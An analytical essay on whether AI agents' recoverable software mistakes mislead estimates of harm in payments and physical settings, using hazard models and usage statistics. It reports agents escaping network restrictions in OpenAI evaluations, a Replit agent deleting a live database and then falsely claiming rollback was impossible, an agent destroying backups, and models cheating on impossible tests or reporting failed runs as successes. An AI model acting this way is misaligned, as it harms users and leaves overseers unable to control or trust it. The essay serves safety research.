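# Whether AI agents' undoable mistakes in software mislead us about their danger elsewhere

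## What the question is, and what makes an action undoable

AI agents are AI systems that can act through tools, for example by running code, sending messages or placing orders. Each use of a tool is a tool call. Software engineers were the first to use agents at scale. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sampled roughly one million tool calls from its customers' traffic for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and nearly 50% of them were for software engineering. Mistakes in software are often easy to undo. If an agent deletes the wrong file, a programmer can often restore it from a saved copy within minutes. But people are also starting to let agents pay out money and control machines, and a saved copy can't recover a payment from a stranger or heal an injury. Much of the public evidence about agents' mistakes therefore comes from a setting where people can undo them,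 and the question is how far that evidence holds where they can't.

### Two claims about the software record

One claim is that the record misleads because it is mild. Observers see many mistakes that ended with the files restored, conclude that agents are fairly safe, and then allow them the same freedom over bank accounts or cranes. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes at length an essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a closely related argument. Rehberger borrows the term "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it for organisations that relax their safety rules, see no harm result, and come to treat the relaxed rules as normal. He argues that companies using AI drop human oversight because "it worked last time". His subject is attacks that have not yet succeeded rather than accidents that people have repaired,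 but in both cases people wrongly infer from good outcomes that the system is safe.

The tianpan.co blog post *The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists* applies the worry to the agents themselves. Models learn to plan in code repositories and in training environments that reset after every episode, so they can try something and back out without penalty. They may then carry this habit to tools that send invoices or transfer funds. This is a conjecture about training that only experiments can settle.

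The rival claim is that the software record is a warning people should heed. On this view, a rise in software accidents, even fully repaired ones, is a leading indicator of permanent damage in other domains, meaning a measure that changes before the damage occurs and helps to predict it. Advocates most often cite an incident between May and July 2026, in which agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by a United Nations expert body called the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes the incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to losing control of AI. It adds that people's success in stopping these agents does not show that they will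 keep control of more capable ones. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, grants that the attack did no major damage but says that nobody knows what a similar one would do to a bank or a hospital.

Both readings draw on a single, well-documented near miss (an event that could have caused serious lasting harm but did not). Other fields take near misses seriously. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the Basel II banking rules, which treat near-miss data as an input to risk management, and the international aviation rules, which require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame. But learning how a failure happens from one near miss is less ambitious than forecasting disasters from a rising number of them, and the second claim in its full form requires that forecast.

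Both claims can be true, because the first concerns outcomes and the second concerns behaviour. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) offers a way to separate the two. It writes the chance that an agent's next attempt has an effect outside its approved limits as *a* × *b*, where *a* is the chance that the agent attempts something out of bounds and *b* is the chance that permissions and other barriers fail to stop the attempt. The same split works for harmful actions generally if we add a recovery rate, *r*, the share of harmful effects that people later undo. Over *N* actions, the expected number of lasting harms is then *N* × *a* × *b* × (1 − *r*).

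Suppose an agent performs a million actions in software, attempts something harmful once in every 10,000, and succeeds half the time. That makes 50 accidents. If people undo 98% of them, one lasting harm remains. If an agent with the same *a* and *b* worked where people can undo only 10%, 45 would remain. Anyone who judged the agent's danger there by its single lasting harm in software would be wrong by a factor of 45, which illustrates the first claim. Now suppose a new model doubles *a*. Lasting harms would rise from one to two in software, which nobody would notice, and from 45 to 90 in the other domain. Accidents in software would rise from 50 to 100, so counting them would give the signal described in the second claim.

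The weak point of the second claim is that the example works only because *a* rises in both places at once. Bouke himself cautions that *a* depends on what the environment offers, what feedback the agent gets and which of its earlier attempts were blocked, so it is not a fixed trait of the agent.

In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, SaaStr, during a code freeze, and told SaaStr's owner that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible. According to *Remediation*, an essay on Jack Vanlightly's blog, the owner tried one anyway and got his data back. Judged by its outcome, the mistake did little harm. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, later rebuilt the incident offline. In one version the test suite shared the live site's database, and in a control version it used a temporary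 one. Current models wiped the live rows in about half of the shared-database sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. Across 108 such rebuilds of 96 reported incidents, agents on five models repeated the original mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, and in at most 1% when the hazard blamed in the incident report was removed. These percentages don't measure *a* for ordinary work, since every rebuild contains a hazard, but they do show that recovering the data did not fix the behaviour that caused the loss.

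### How people undo a mistake in software

Rollback is possible because the state of a computer system is information, and information is easy to copy. Version control systems, most commonly Git, keep every version of a file that a programmer commits, so anyone with access can return to an earlier one. A backup is a separate copy, usually made on a schedule, while a snapshot preserves a whole disk or database as it stood at one moment. With delayed deletion, the system hides a deleted record and erases it days or weeks later. Many databases also keep a journal of each operation, written before the operation is carried out, so an operator can work backwards through the changes. All of these methods work only if someone set them up before the mistake and kept the copy out of the agent's reach. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) describes how, in April 2026, one command from an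 agent at the small software company PocketOS deleted both the live database and its backups.

### Five classes and three conditions

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) defines a vocabulary for deciding, before an agent acts, whether anyone could undo the action. The vocabulary has five classes, each with a default rule for how much freedom the agent gets.

| Class | What recovery would take | Default rule for the agent | Example |
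|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside has changed | Act | Listing pending changes in Git |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen replaced | Act, then notify | An ordinary Git commit |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, to an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Creating a database table |
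| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort; includes changes to access rights and to physical things | Ask every time | Closing a browser tab |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would suffice | Never act alone | Delivering content to outsiders |

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration (the R1 case). Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the actor must already be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the change. They point out that an audit log can meet the first condition and fail the other two.

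Other writers use three terms for actions that change something, and these are more convenient for most purposes. An action is reversible if someone with the necessary power can fully restore the earlier state before others have acted on the change. It is compensable if nobody can erase it but someone can make up for its effects at a bounded cost. It is irreversible if neither is possible. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, trace the distinction to 1980s database research on "sagas", long transactions in which a compensating step can offset a completed one. R1, R2 and R4 correspond to the three terms. R3 fits less well because it depends on whose powers one considers. If an agent locks an account that only an administrator can reopen, the change is reversible for the administrator but hard to recover for the agent. Cost also makes the categories less distinct. *Cost-Sensitive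 Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no question with a budget, *k*, and counts an action as reversible within *k* if undoing it costs no more than *k*.

The most common borderline case is a sent email. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, and *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical programs, treats a mistaken notification the same way. Waghmare and Sufi put the intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Anthropic also used an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action when it estimated that such actions make up 0.8% of tool calls. The right label probably depends on the content, since a correction can fix an invitation with the wrong time but can't make a recipient forget a password. Even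 people who use the same rules disagree on labels. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools from his and Waghmare's registry, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, his ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools and were stricter for 67.

### The conditions applied to four actions

Suppose an agent edits a private text file under version control. The edit is R1 because the old version is on record, the agent has permission to write it back, and nobody else has opened the file. The third condition can quickly stop being true. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on four small files, restoring a saved copy worked every time if nobody had changed the file since. If someone else had edited it, restoring the copy erased their work every time. A method that compares the versions and removes only the agent's change kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision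 to a person when they were on the same line. In a similar database test, deleting a table the agent had created also destroyed a row that someone had added later, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens, but they are a reason to suspect that some recoveries reported as complete were not.

Suppose a shop's agent charges a customer the wrong amount. Until the payment completes, the shop can cancel it at no cost, according to the payment processor Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*. The customer's phone may already have shown an alert, but Waghmare and Sufi ignore incidental notifications if the change itself is recoverable, so the cancelled payment is R1. Once the payment has gone through, the shop can refund it, but Stripe keeps its processing fee. The refund is a second transaction with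 a known price, so the charge is now R2. Timing can blur that boundary, because a refund soon after the charge may go through as a "reversal", which removes the charge from the customer's statement, according to *How do I refund orders?* from the online shop software maker WooCommerce. An agent acting for the buyer would find the same payment harder to undo. It cannot issue the refund and has to persuade the shop or open a dispute with the card company, so for that agent the payment is R3.

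Suppose an agent sends cryptocurrency to the wrong address and the transfer settles. The first condition holds very well, because the blockchain keeps a permanent record of who held what. The second fails because, according to the FTC, the US consumer regulator, the payer can usually get the money back only if the recipient returns it. The third also fails, since an outsider now has the funds. One might argue for R3 if the recipient is a known supplier with a reputation to protect. If the recipient is a stranger or a thief, the transfer is R4 despite the complete record.

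*A robot dropping a load.* An agent opens a gripper too early and a crate falls. Sensors may have logged where the crate was and how it was held, but the log only describes the crate and cannot restore it. If the crate survives, a worker can lift it back into place. If it held ordinary stock, the owner can buy more, and the loss is compensable in the everyday sense, although Waghmare and Sufi place changes of physical state in R3 as a group. If it landed on someone's foot, the action is irreversible. The class of the action therefore depends on what was in the crate and who was standing below, and the agent may not have known either. Waghmare and Sufi's classes also leave out malfunctions, since they describe what follows when a tool does what the agent asked of it. They cover a gripper that opens on command but not one that slips, though either can drop a load.

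### Why the domain does not decide the matter

In each of these cases the class changed while the action stayed the same. Reversibility depends on both the action and the system in which it happens, since no arrangement of backups can reverse a leak, and reading a file needs no backup. The tianpan.co post is less accurate in attributing it to the system alone ("reversibility is not a property of the action"). Closing a browser tab with unsaved text in it shows how much the system matters. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened such tabs in three browsers, text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, while text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

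So both software and other fields have reversible and irreversible actions. In finance, for example, a shop can reverse a payment if it cancels in time. Irreversible actions in software are not unusual. Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 software tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that change something, 115 are labelled R4. The labels are drafts, and they describe what tools can do, without weighting for how often agents use them. Disclosure is the clearest case of an irreversible action. If an agent posts a customer list to a public page, version control has nothing to restore, because the company still has its list and the database is intact. An administrator can take the page down in seconds, but anyone who copied the list in the meantime still has it.

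## What a repaired mistake can tell us about unrepaired ones

Restoring a deleted file repairs the damage but doesn't change the behaviour that caused it, as the reconstruction of the Replit incident showed. What we can learn from that behaviour about payments or machinery depends on which of three rates carry over to those settings: the attempt rate *a*, the success rate *b* and the recovery rate *r*.

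### Attempts, barriers and stopping

Bouke takes *a* and *b* from a larger model of an agent's run, in which the agent makes up to *K* attempts at a task. The run ends if an attempt completes the task within the approved limits, is a safe stop (the agent reports that the task is infeasible or hands it to a person), or has an effect outside the limits, which Bouke calls an escape. Otherwise the agent tries again, even if a barrier has just blocked it. Statisticians call this a competing-hazards model because whichever ending comes first rules out the others. A hazard is the chance of a given ending at the next attempt, if the run has lasted that long.

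Write *s*, *g* and *e* for the hazards of completion, safe stopping and escape, and *h* for their sum. If the hazards stay constant, the chance of an escape within *K* attempts is

(*e* / *h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)ᴷ].

Bouke gives an example in which an agent has ten attempts and never stops safely. If completion and escape each have a hazard of 1% per attempt, the chance of an escape is 9.2%. If each has a hazard of 10%, the chance is 44.6%, although the two endings remain equally likely at every attempt. The number of attempts allowed matters just as much. With both hazards at 1%, an agent allowed 3 attempts escapes in about 3% of runs, and an agent allowed 100 escapes in about 43%. People can let an agent keep trying where they can undo what goes wrong, so coding agents probably get more attempts than agents that pay invoices. If so, the accident rate per run in software could overstate the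 rate elsewhere, even for an agent that behaves identically at each attempt.

Giving a model a safe way to stop also changes the result. In ImpossibleBench, a benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, the tests contradict the written specification, so a coding model can pass only by cheating. When OpenAI's GPT-5 could flag a task for a person instead, its cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Bouke considers this consistent with a higher *g*, but points out that the option may also have changed how often the model tried to cheat.

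The escape hazard is exactly *a* × *b*, because Bouke defines *b* as the chance that an out-of-bounds attempt takes effect, given that the agent makes it at that point in that run. Two evaluations in his survey recorded both attempts and effects. In one, by Yu, Carroll and Bentley, agents on one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. In the other, 23 of 25 runs contained an attempt and 3 contained an effect. Anyone who saw only the effects, 41% against 12%, would think the second agent much better behaved, though it made attempts at least as often. Published incident reports usually leave *a* unknown because they describe the attempt that got through and omit how many failed.

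Bouke cautions that *a* depends on the environment. Similarly, *b* depends on which attempt the agent chose, since attempts differ in their chance of success. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates how much the environment can matter. Averaged over the same 16 models, agents did collateral damage in 1.5% of runs on clean tasks and in 25.2% of runs on matching tasks with a boundary hazard added. An accident rate measured in software therefore reflects the hazards of software as well as the agents, and we can't apply it to payments without some reason to think that the hazards there are similar.

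### Recovery and severity

Bouke's model covers events only up to the effect. His proposed log has a field for any later recovery, but his formulas leave recovery out. There is good reason to treat *r* as mainly a fact about the domain. Zhai and colleagues argue that how hard an action is to undo depends on the available tools, not the agent's skill. Once a payment has settled, even a better planner can't reverse it, but adding a refund function to the payment system might let even a poor planner return the money.

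But *r* depends partly on the agent. The PocketOS agent destroyed the backups needed for recovery, and the Replit agent's false report could have stopped its user from trying a rollback. An average *r* can also mislead. If 99 of every 100 harmful effects are overwritten files, all of which people restore, and the other is a leaked password, the recovery rate is 99% overall but zero for leaks.

The formula also counts harms without measuring their size. Forty crushed boxes may matter less than one leaked set of medical records. Multiplying the expected number of lasting harms by the average loss from each gives an expected loss. But a few very large losses can dominate that average, and a short record may contain none of them. It is safer to estimate severity separately than to fold it into *r*, because readers could easily mistake "99% recovered" for "99% less dangerous".

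### One agent in three settings

In each setting below, the same agent performs a million actions and makes one harmful attempt in every 10,000. The settings have different values of *b* and *r*, and all the figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| Setting | *b* | *r* | Harmful effects | Lasting harms | Chance of no lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.5 | 0.99 | 50 | 0.5 | 61% |
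| Payments | 0.5 | 0.30 | 50 | 35 | Almost zero |
| Physical work | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50 | 47.5 | Almost zero |
| Payments with approval gates | 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 70% |

The counts are expected values, and the last column assumes that harms occur independently. Someone who counts only lasting harms has about a 61% chance of seeing none in software, and might then trust the agent just as much with payments or machinery, which is the first claim's error.

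The last row shows the opposite error. Suppose the company adds approval gates, which require a person to confirm each payment, and these cut *b* from 0.5 to 0.005. Lasting harms in payments fall to 0.35, below the figure for software. Applying software's lasting-harm rate to payments would now overestimate the danger slightly. If we instead assumed that 70% of the 50 accidents in software would be permanent in payments, we would predict 35 lasting harms, a hundred times too many.

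The direction of the error therefore depends on whether the barriers in the new setting make up for the inability to undo mistakes. With these numbers, they do so only if they stop more than about 99.3% of harmful attempts (*b* below about 0.007). If reviewers let one harmful payment in ten through, the expected number of lasting harms is 7. Companies have good reason to build stronger barriers in such settings, but people who approve payments all day would find it hard to stop 99.3% of the harmful ones.

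### How much a clean record can show

Observers who have seen no lasting harm in *n* actions can still put a limit on its rate. If each action independently causes lasting harm with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, and lower when *p* is higher. The "rule of three" therefore takes 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no deaths in a series of more than 30 patients. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AI safety tests, where no harmful outputs in 520 prompts puts the upper bound at about one in 174.

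If a million software actions caused no lasting harm, the bound would be 3 per million. In the example, the true rate in software is 0.5 per million, so the bound holds. But the true rate in ungated payments is 35 per million, so the same bound would be too low there by more than a factor of ten. The bound applies to the whole product *a* × *b* × (1 − *r*), and in software the last factor is 0.01. Dividing the bound by 0.01 limits *a* × *b* to 300 per million. Multiplying that by 0.70, the share of harmful payments that nobody recovers, gives a bound of 210 per million for payments. The same steps give 285 per million for physical work. If *a* or *b* also differs between the settings, the bound needs a further correction for each one that differs.

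Better recovery in software makes a clean record there less informative about other places. If people recovered from 99.9% of harmful effects instead of 99%, the bound for payments would rise tenfold, from 210 to 2,100 per million. The estimate of *r* therefore has to be very accurate.

Counting the repaired mistakes as well helps a great deal. Fifty accidents in a million actions put *a* × *b* between about 37 and 66 per million, with 95% confidence. Multiplying by 0.70 gives between 26 and 46 lasting harms per million payments, a far narrower range than "no more than 210". Most of the information the software record holds about payments is in the accidents that ended well, which people have the least reason to report.

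Rescaled bounds also need some care when people use them to make decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations. Suppose a company compares its payment agent with human clerks who cause an estimated 100 lasting harms per million payments. If it uses the agent's upper bound of 210, it will keep the clerks, even though the agent's true rate in the example is 35.

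The rule of three also assumes independent trials, but an agent's actions within one session are rarely independent. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each cluster and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With clusters of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A million actions then carry about as much information as 294,000 independent ones, and the software bound rises from 3 to about 10 per million. Kaur calls this a rough approximation, but the bound certainly rises, because correlation makes a clean record more likely to occur by luck.

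A clean record may also mean that nobody noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells them to check, for any count of zero, how thoroughly the investigators looked and how many patients they followed for how long. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that the test inputs may have happened to be easy, or the checker may have missed real failures. An agent's own account is a poor check, since in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, most runs that ended in the wrong state also reported success.

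### What it takes to carry evidence across

Kaur points out that even a perfect record in one setting puts no upper bound on harm in another unless some assumption links the two. The harmful cases may be almost absent from the first setting and common in the second. For example, an agent that works only in a code repository has no invoices to pay, so we can't tell from its record there whether it would pay the same invoice twice.

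Even when it is reasonable to assume that a new setting is no more dangerous than the old one, a good record in the old one can add little evidence about the new. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven without failure in winter and will now drive in summer, in the same city. In the example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because adverse conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 failure-free summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence that the car fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios rises from 84.4% with no winter evidence to 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios, then levels off as more winter driving is added.

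Moving an agent from software to payments is a bigger change than moving a car from winter to summer. The assessor's premise that the new setting is no worse is false for lasting harm if *r* falls from 0.99 to 0.30 and nothing else changes. The premise could be true for harmful effects before recovery if the payment system has strong gates. An assessor would do better to argue about *a* × *b* and estimate *r* separately than to make one argument about lasting harm.

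Some harms take several steps, and an agent's chance of completing them depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) models a dangerous task as a chain of *k* milestones, each of which the agent passes with probability *p*. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing within *B* attempts is roughly *Bp*ᵏ when success is rare. If it keeps every milestone it has passed, the chance is roughly (*Bp*)ᵏ/*k*!. With two milestones, *p* at one in 1,000 and 100 attempts, keeping milestones raises the chance from about 0.01% to about 0.5%.

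The same test record can therefore support very different claims, depending on whether failures erase the agent's progress. Suppose testers start an agent ten times at each of four milestones and it fails every time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that, if each failure erases all progress, the testers can claim with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in up to 169 attempts (or 185 with a computer-assisted bound). If the agent keeps its progress, they can make that claim for only 10 attempts. Rolling back a software environment is not a full reset if the agent has already copied a password somewhere the rollback does not reach, though it may look like one.

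Their guarantee also needs what they call a transport assumption, which the tests do not check. After every possible history of earlier attempts, the success rate in testing must be at least as high as in deployment. Limiting the average success rate is not enough. Suppose one campaign in 100 takes place on a misconfigured system where every attempt succeeds, and every attempt in the other 99 fails. The average success rate is 1%, so treating the steps as independent would give a one in 10,000 chance of completing two of them. The true chance is one in 100. A shared password or an overly broad permission could link an agent's successes in this way.

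### When a rise in software accidents would be a valid warning

Forecasting from a rising count requires more than bounding a rate. Road-safety researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1960s, because crashes at any one junction are too rare to study directly. Instead, they count "conflicts", situations in which two road users would risk colliding if neither changed course. *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, by Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, describes a formula proposed by Ezra Hauer, in which the expected number of crashes equals the number of conflicts times the crash-to-conflict ratio. How well the formula predicts crashes depends on how precisely people can estimate the ratio and how stable it is across places and times.

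For agents, the corresponding ratio is the number of lasting harms in payments divided by the number of accidents in software. In the ungated example it is 35 to 50, or 0.7. Using subscripts for the two settings, it equals

(*N*ₚ / *N*ₛ) × (*a*ₚ / *a*ₛ) × (*b*ₚ / *b*ₛ) × (1 − *r*ₚ).

Changing any of these factors changes the ratio. Software's own recovery rate is not one of them, because the indicator counts accidents before anyone repairs them.

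A repaired mistake can tell us about an unrepaired one only if the two share a cause. An agent that wipes the live database because it assumed it was in a test environment may have the same fault as one that pays the wrong supplier because it assumed an account number was current. Misusing a Git command, however, has no obvious counterpart in payments. Counts of accidents by cause are therefore more useful than a total. In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) set two requirements for using near-crashes in place of crashes. The two must have similar or identical causes, and their frequencies must be strongly linked across different settings. Using data from a study of 100 instrumented cars, they compared 68 crashes with 760 near-crashes and found no contributing factor that appeared only in the crashes. The largest difference was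 that drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes and 66% of crashes. Guo and colleagues could not test the causes directly, so they used the similarity of contributing factors as indirect evidence.

Comparing accident rates requires knowing how many actions agents took in both settings. If agents take twice as many actions and have twice as many accidents, their accident rate has not changed. Voluntary accident reports rarely include the number of actions taken. Drug regulators have the same difficulty with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises companies not to use such reports to calculate how common a side effect is.

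The ratio must also be fairly stable. Guo and colleagues found that the ratio of crashes to near-crashes did not change significantly with lighting, weather, or the driver's age group or gender, but did vary with traffic conditions, the shape of the road and the state of its surface. As a result, adding near-crashes to the data consistently made risky conditions look less risky than crashes alone did. A consistent bias like that would be tolerable in a warning, which only has to show that danger is rising. But Davis and colleagues cite studies in which crashes sometimes increased with traffic conflicts, sometimes decreased, and sometimes showed no relation to them.

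Estimating the ratio for agents requires a count of lasting harms in payments, but the indicator was meant to avoid waiting for those harms. Comparing software accidents with wrong payments that the company caught and refunded would partly solve this problem. It would test the ratios of *a* and *b* and leave only *r* to estimate separately.

Finally, the warning has to arrive in time to be useful. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, applies a formal version of this requirement by building its leading indicators from data series that move like the business cycle but turn before it does. Software accidents are numerous, so a change in their rate shows up quickly. If *a* doubles in the example, 100,000 software actions would produce about 10 accidents instead of 5, and a count of 10 or more would occur only about 3% of the time if nothing had changed. Seeing the same rise from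 5 to 10 in software's lasting harms would take ten million actions. Quick detection does not guarantee an early warning, however. If a company gives a new model to its programmers and its payments department on the same day, the only lead comes from the programmers using it more heavily. The lead could be long enough to act on if the programmers use the model for several months first.

### How fixes can break the link

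Fixing the causes of software accidents can make their count a less reliable guide to harm elsewhere. Suppose that half of the 50 software accidents come from causes found only in software, such as misused Git commands, and half from a habit of acting on unchecked assumptions, which also accounts for the 35 lasting harms in payments. If a developer eliminates the causes found only in software, software accidents fall to 25, but lasting harms in payments stay at 35. Anyone still using the old ratio of 0.7 lasting harms in payments per software accident would predict 17 or 18 and wrongly conclude that the developer had halved them.

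Medical researchers have studied this problem in trials that measure a "surrogate endpoint", such as blood pressure, in place of the outcome that matters, such as strokes. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate. One of them, listed in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, is that the surrogate's relation to the true outcome should be the same in the treated and untreated groups. The accident count fails that test, because 25 accidents after the developer's fix correspond to as many lasting harms in payments as 50 did before.

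A fix can even reduce an agent's accidents in software while making it more dangerous elsewhere. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* discusses the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Something similar could happen if a developer rewarded an agent for saving a copy of everything before changing it. The agent might cause fewer accidents in software but also learn to act more boldly, which would be dangerous in a payment system where a saved copy can't undo a payment.

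Whether the software accident count remains a useful guide to danger elsewhere depends on which rate a fix changes. More frequent backups raise *r* in software but don't change the accident count, so it remains as useful a warning as before. Tighter permissions in software lower *b* there, so the count falls even though the agent is as likely as before to attempt something harmful. Training the agent to check its assumptions lowers *a*, perhaps in both settings, in which case the count and the danger fall together. But training can also have narrow effects. Kaur describes models that learn to refuse particular wordings of a harmful request but still comply when someone rephrases it. Similarly, an agent that has learned not to run one deletion command may be no more careful with payments.

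One remedy is to record blocked attempts as well as those that get through, as Bouke recommends for evaluations. If a company tightens an agent's permissions and accidents fall by 90% while attempts stay level, the log will show that the agent has not become more careful. Only 23 of the 102 evaluations Bouke examined distinguished blocked attempts from those that got through, even in part.

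## Usage data: how often agents take actions that cannot be undone

The 0.8% estimate for irreversible actions comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study, which has the most direct public figures on such actions. The study sampled 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which customers' programs send requests to Claude. About 8,000 of the calls appeared irreversible. Nearly half of all sampled calls were for software engineering. About 80% of all sampled calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

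### How Claude classified the calls

Privacy rules barred Anthropic's staff from reading the customers' data, so they had Claude classify each call. Claude read the conversation so far and the customer's standing instructions to the agent, then judged whether a person was involved and whether anyone could reverse the action. It also scored the call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10.

When staff checked a set of these judgements by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes said a person was involved when none was. A transcript can contain a human's words without a human in charge, for instance when an agent is moderating users' messages. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. The figures may also miss some human involvement, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later in systems that Anthropic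 can't see.

With a sample this large, chance alone could move the 0.8% by only about 0.02 percentage points. Misclassification could move it much further because irreversible actions are so rare. If Claude wrongly labeled one in 200 reversible actions irreversible, those errors would account for nearly 5,000 of the 8,000 calls labeled irreversible. If it instead missed half of the irreversible actions, the true number would be about double. The figure also depends on what counts as irreversible, as the disagreement over how to class a sent email showed.

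Counting calls also gives more weight to agents that make many of them, as Anthropic acknowledges. For example, a coding agent might make 200 calls to fix a bug, all of them reversible, while a billing agent makes five calls to settle an invoice, the last of which is an irreversible payment. If customers run equal numbers of both tasks, half of all tasks end in an irreversible action, but only about 0.5% of calls are irreversible. The 0.8% is a share of calls, so the share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher.

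Some of the actions may not have happened. Anthropic can see an agent order a cryptocurrency trade but can't tell whether an exchange carried it out, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were security tests. This uncertainty affects the riskiest groups of calls most. The group with the highest average risk score listed, 6.0, consisted of code that secretly sent out access keys while disguised as a normal feature. Another group, which scored 4.8, involved moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. If many of these were tests, the sample overstates how often agents do such things for real. But the study also drops any group with too few calls or customers, so rare uses would not appear in the list.

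The study reports the share of irreversible calls and the share with safeguards separately. If safeguards were spread evenly, about 1,600 of the 8,000 irreversible calls would have come from agents with no visible safeguard, but the spread may be uneven. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Nobody has shown whether human involvement also falls as actions get harder to undo.

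### How users loosen their control

Anthropic studied users' trust in Claude Code, its own coding agent, where it can follow whole sessions. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work from the user's message until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, which need more correction. The auto-approval data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came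 out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to hand over control from the start.

If Anthropic's explanation is right, this style of supervision depends heavily on being able to undo what the agent does. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one before it happens, but a user who interrupts usually does so after the agent has acted. That is good enough in a code repository, where the user can restore the files and give new instructions, but it is too late if a payment has just settled. The same 9% could therefore reflect good oversight of a coding agent and poor oversight of one that pays invoices.

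Anthropic gives reasons to doubt that the pattern will carry over to other fields. Software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it, test it and compare versions before releasing it. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, so trust may grow more slowly or take another form. That would be reassuring if people decided how much to trust agents separately in each field, but the study's evidence on trust comes almost entirely from programming and can't show whether they do.

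Later figures suggest that approval had already become a weak check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Most prompts concern safe commands, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they are evidently willing to refuse when they have something substantial to read.

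In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review the default for most subscribers. A classifier now checks each tool call and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The February figures for auto-approval therefore describe a product in which people were the main check, and a repeat of the study would partly measure the new default. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, though its published test data come from Claude Code. The company is thus extending an arrangement from software to more general work. Whether the evidence supports this depends on how similar the hazards are, which usage counts can't measure.

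### What the tools permit

A second way to measure exposure is by what agents' tools could do, regardless of how agents use them. In the registry that Waghmare and Sufi compiled, 115 of the 203 tools that change something have the draft label R4 (irreversible), which is 57%, far above 0.8%.

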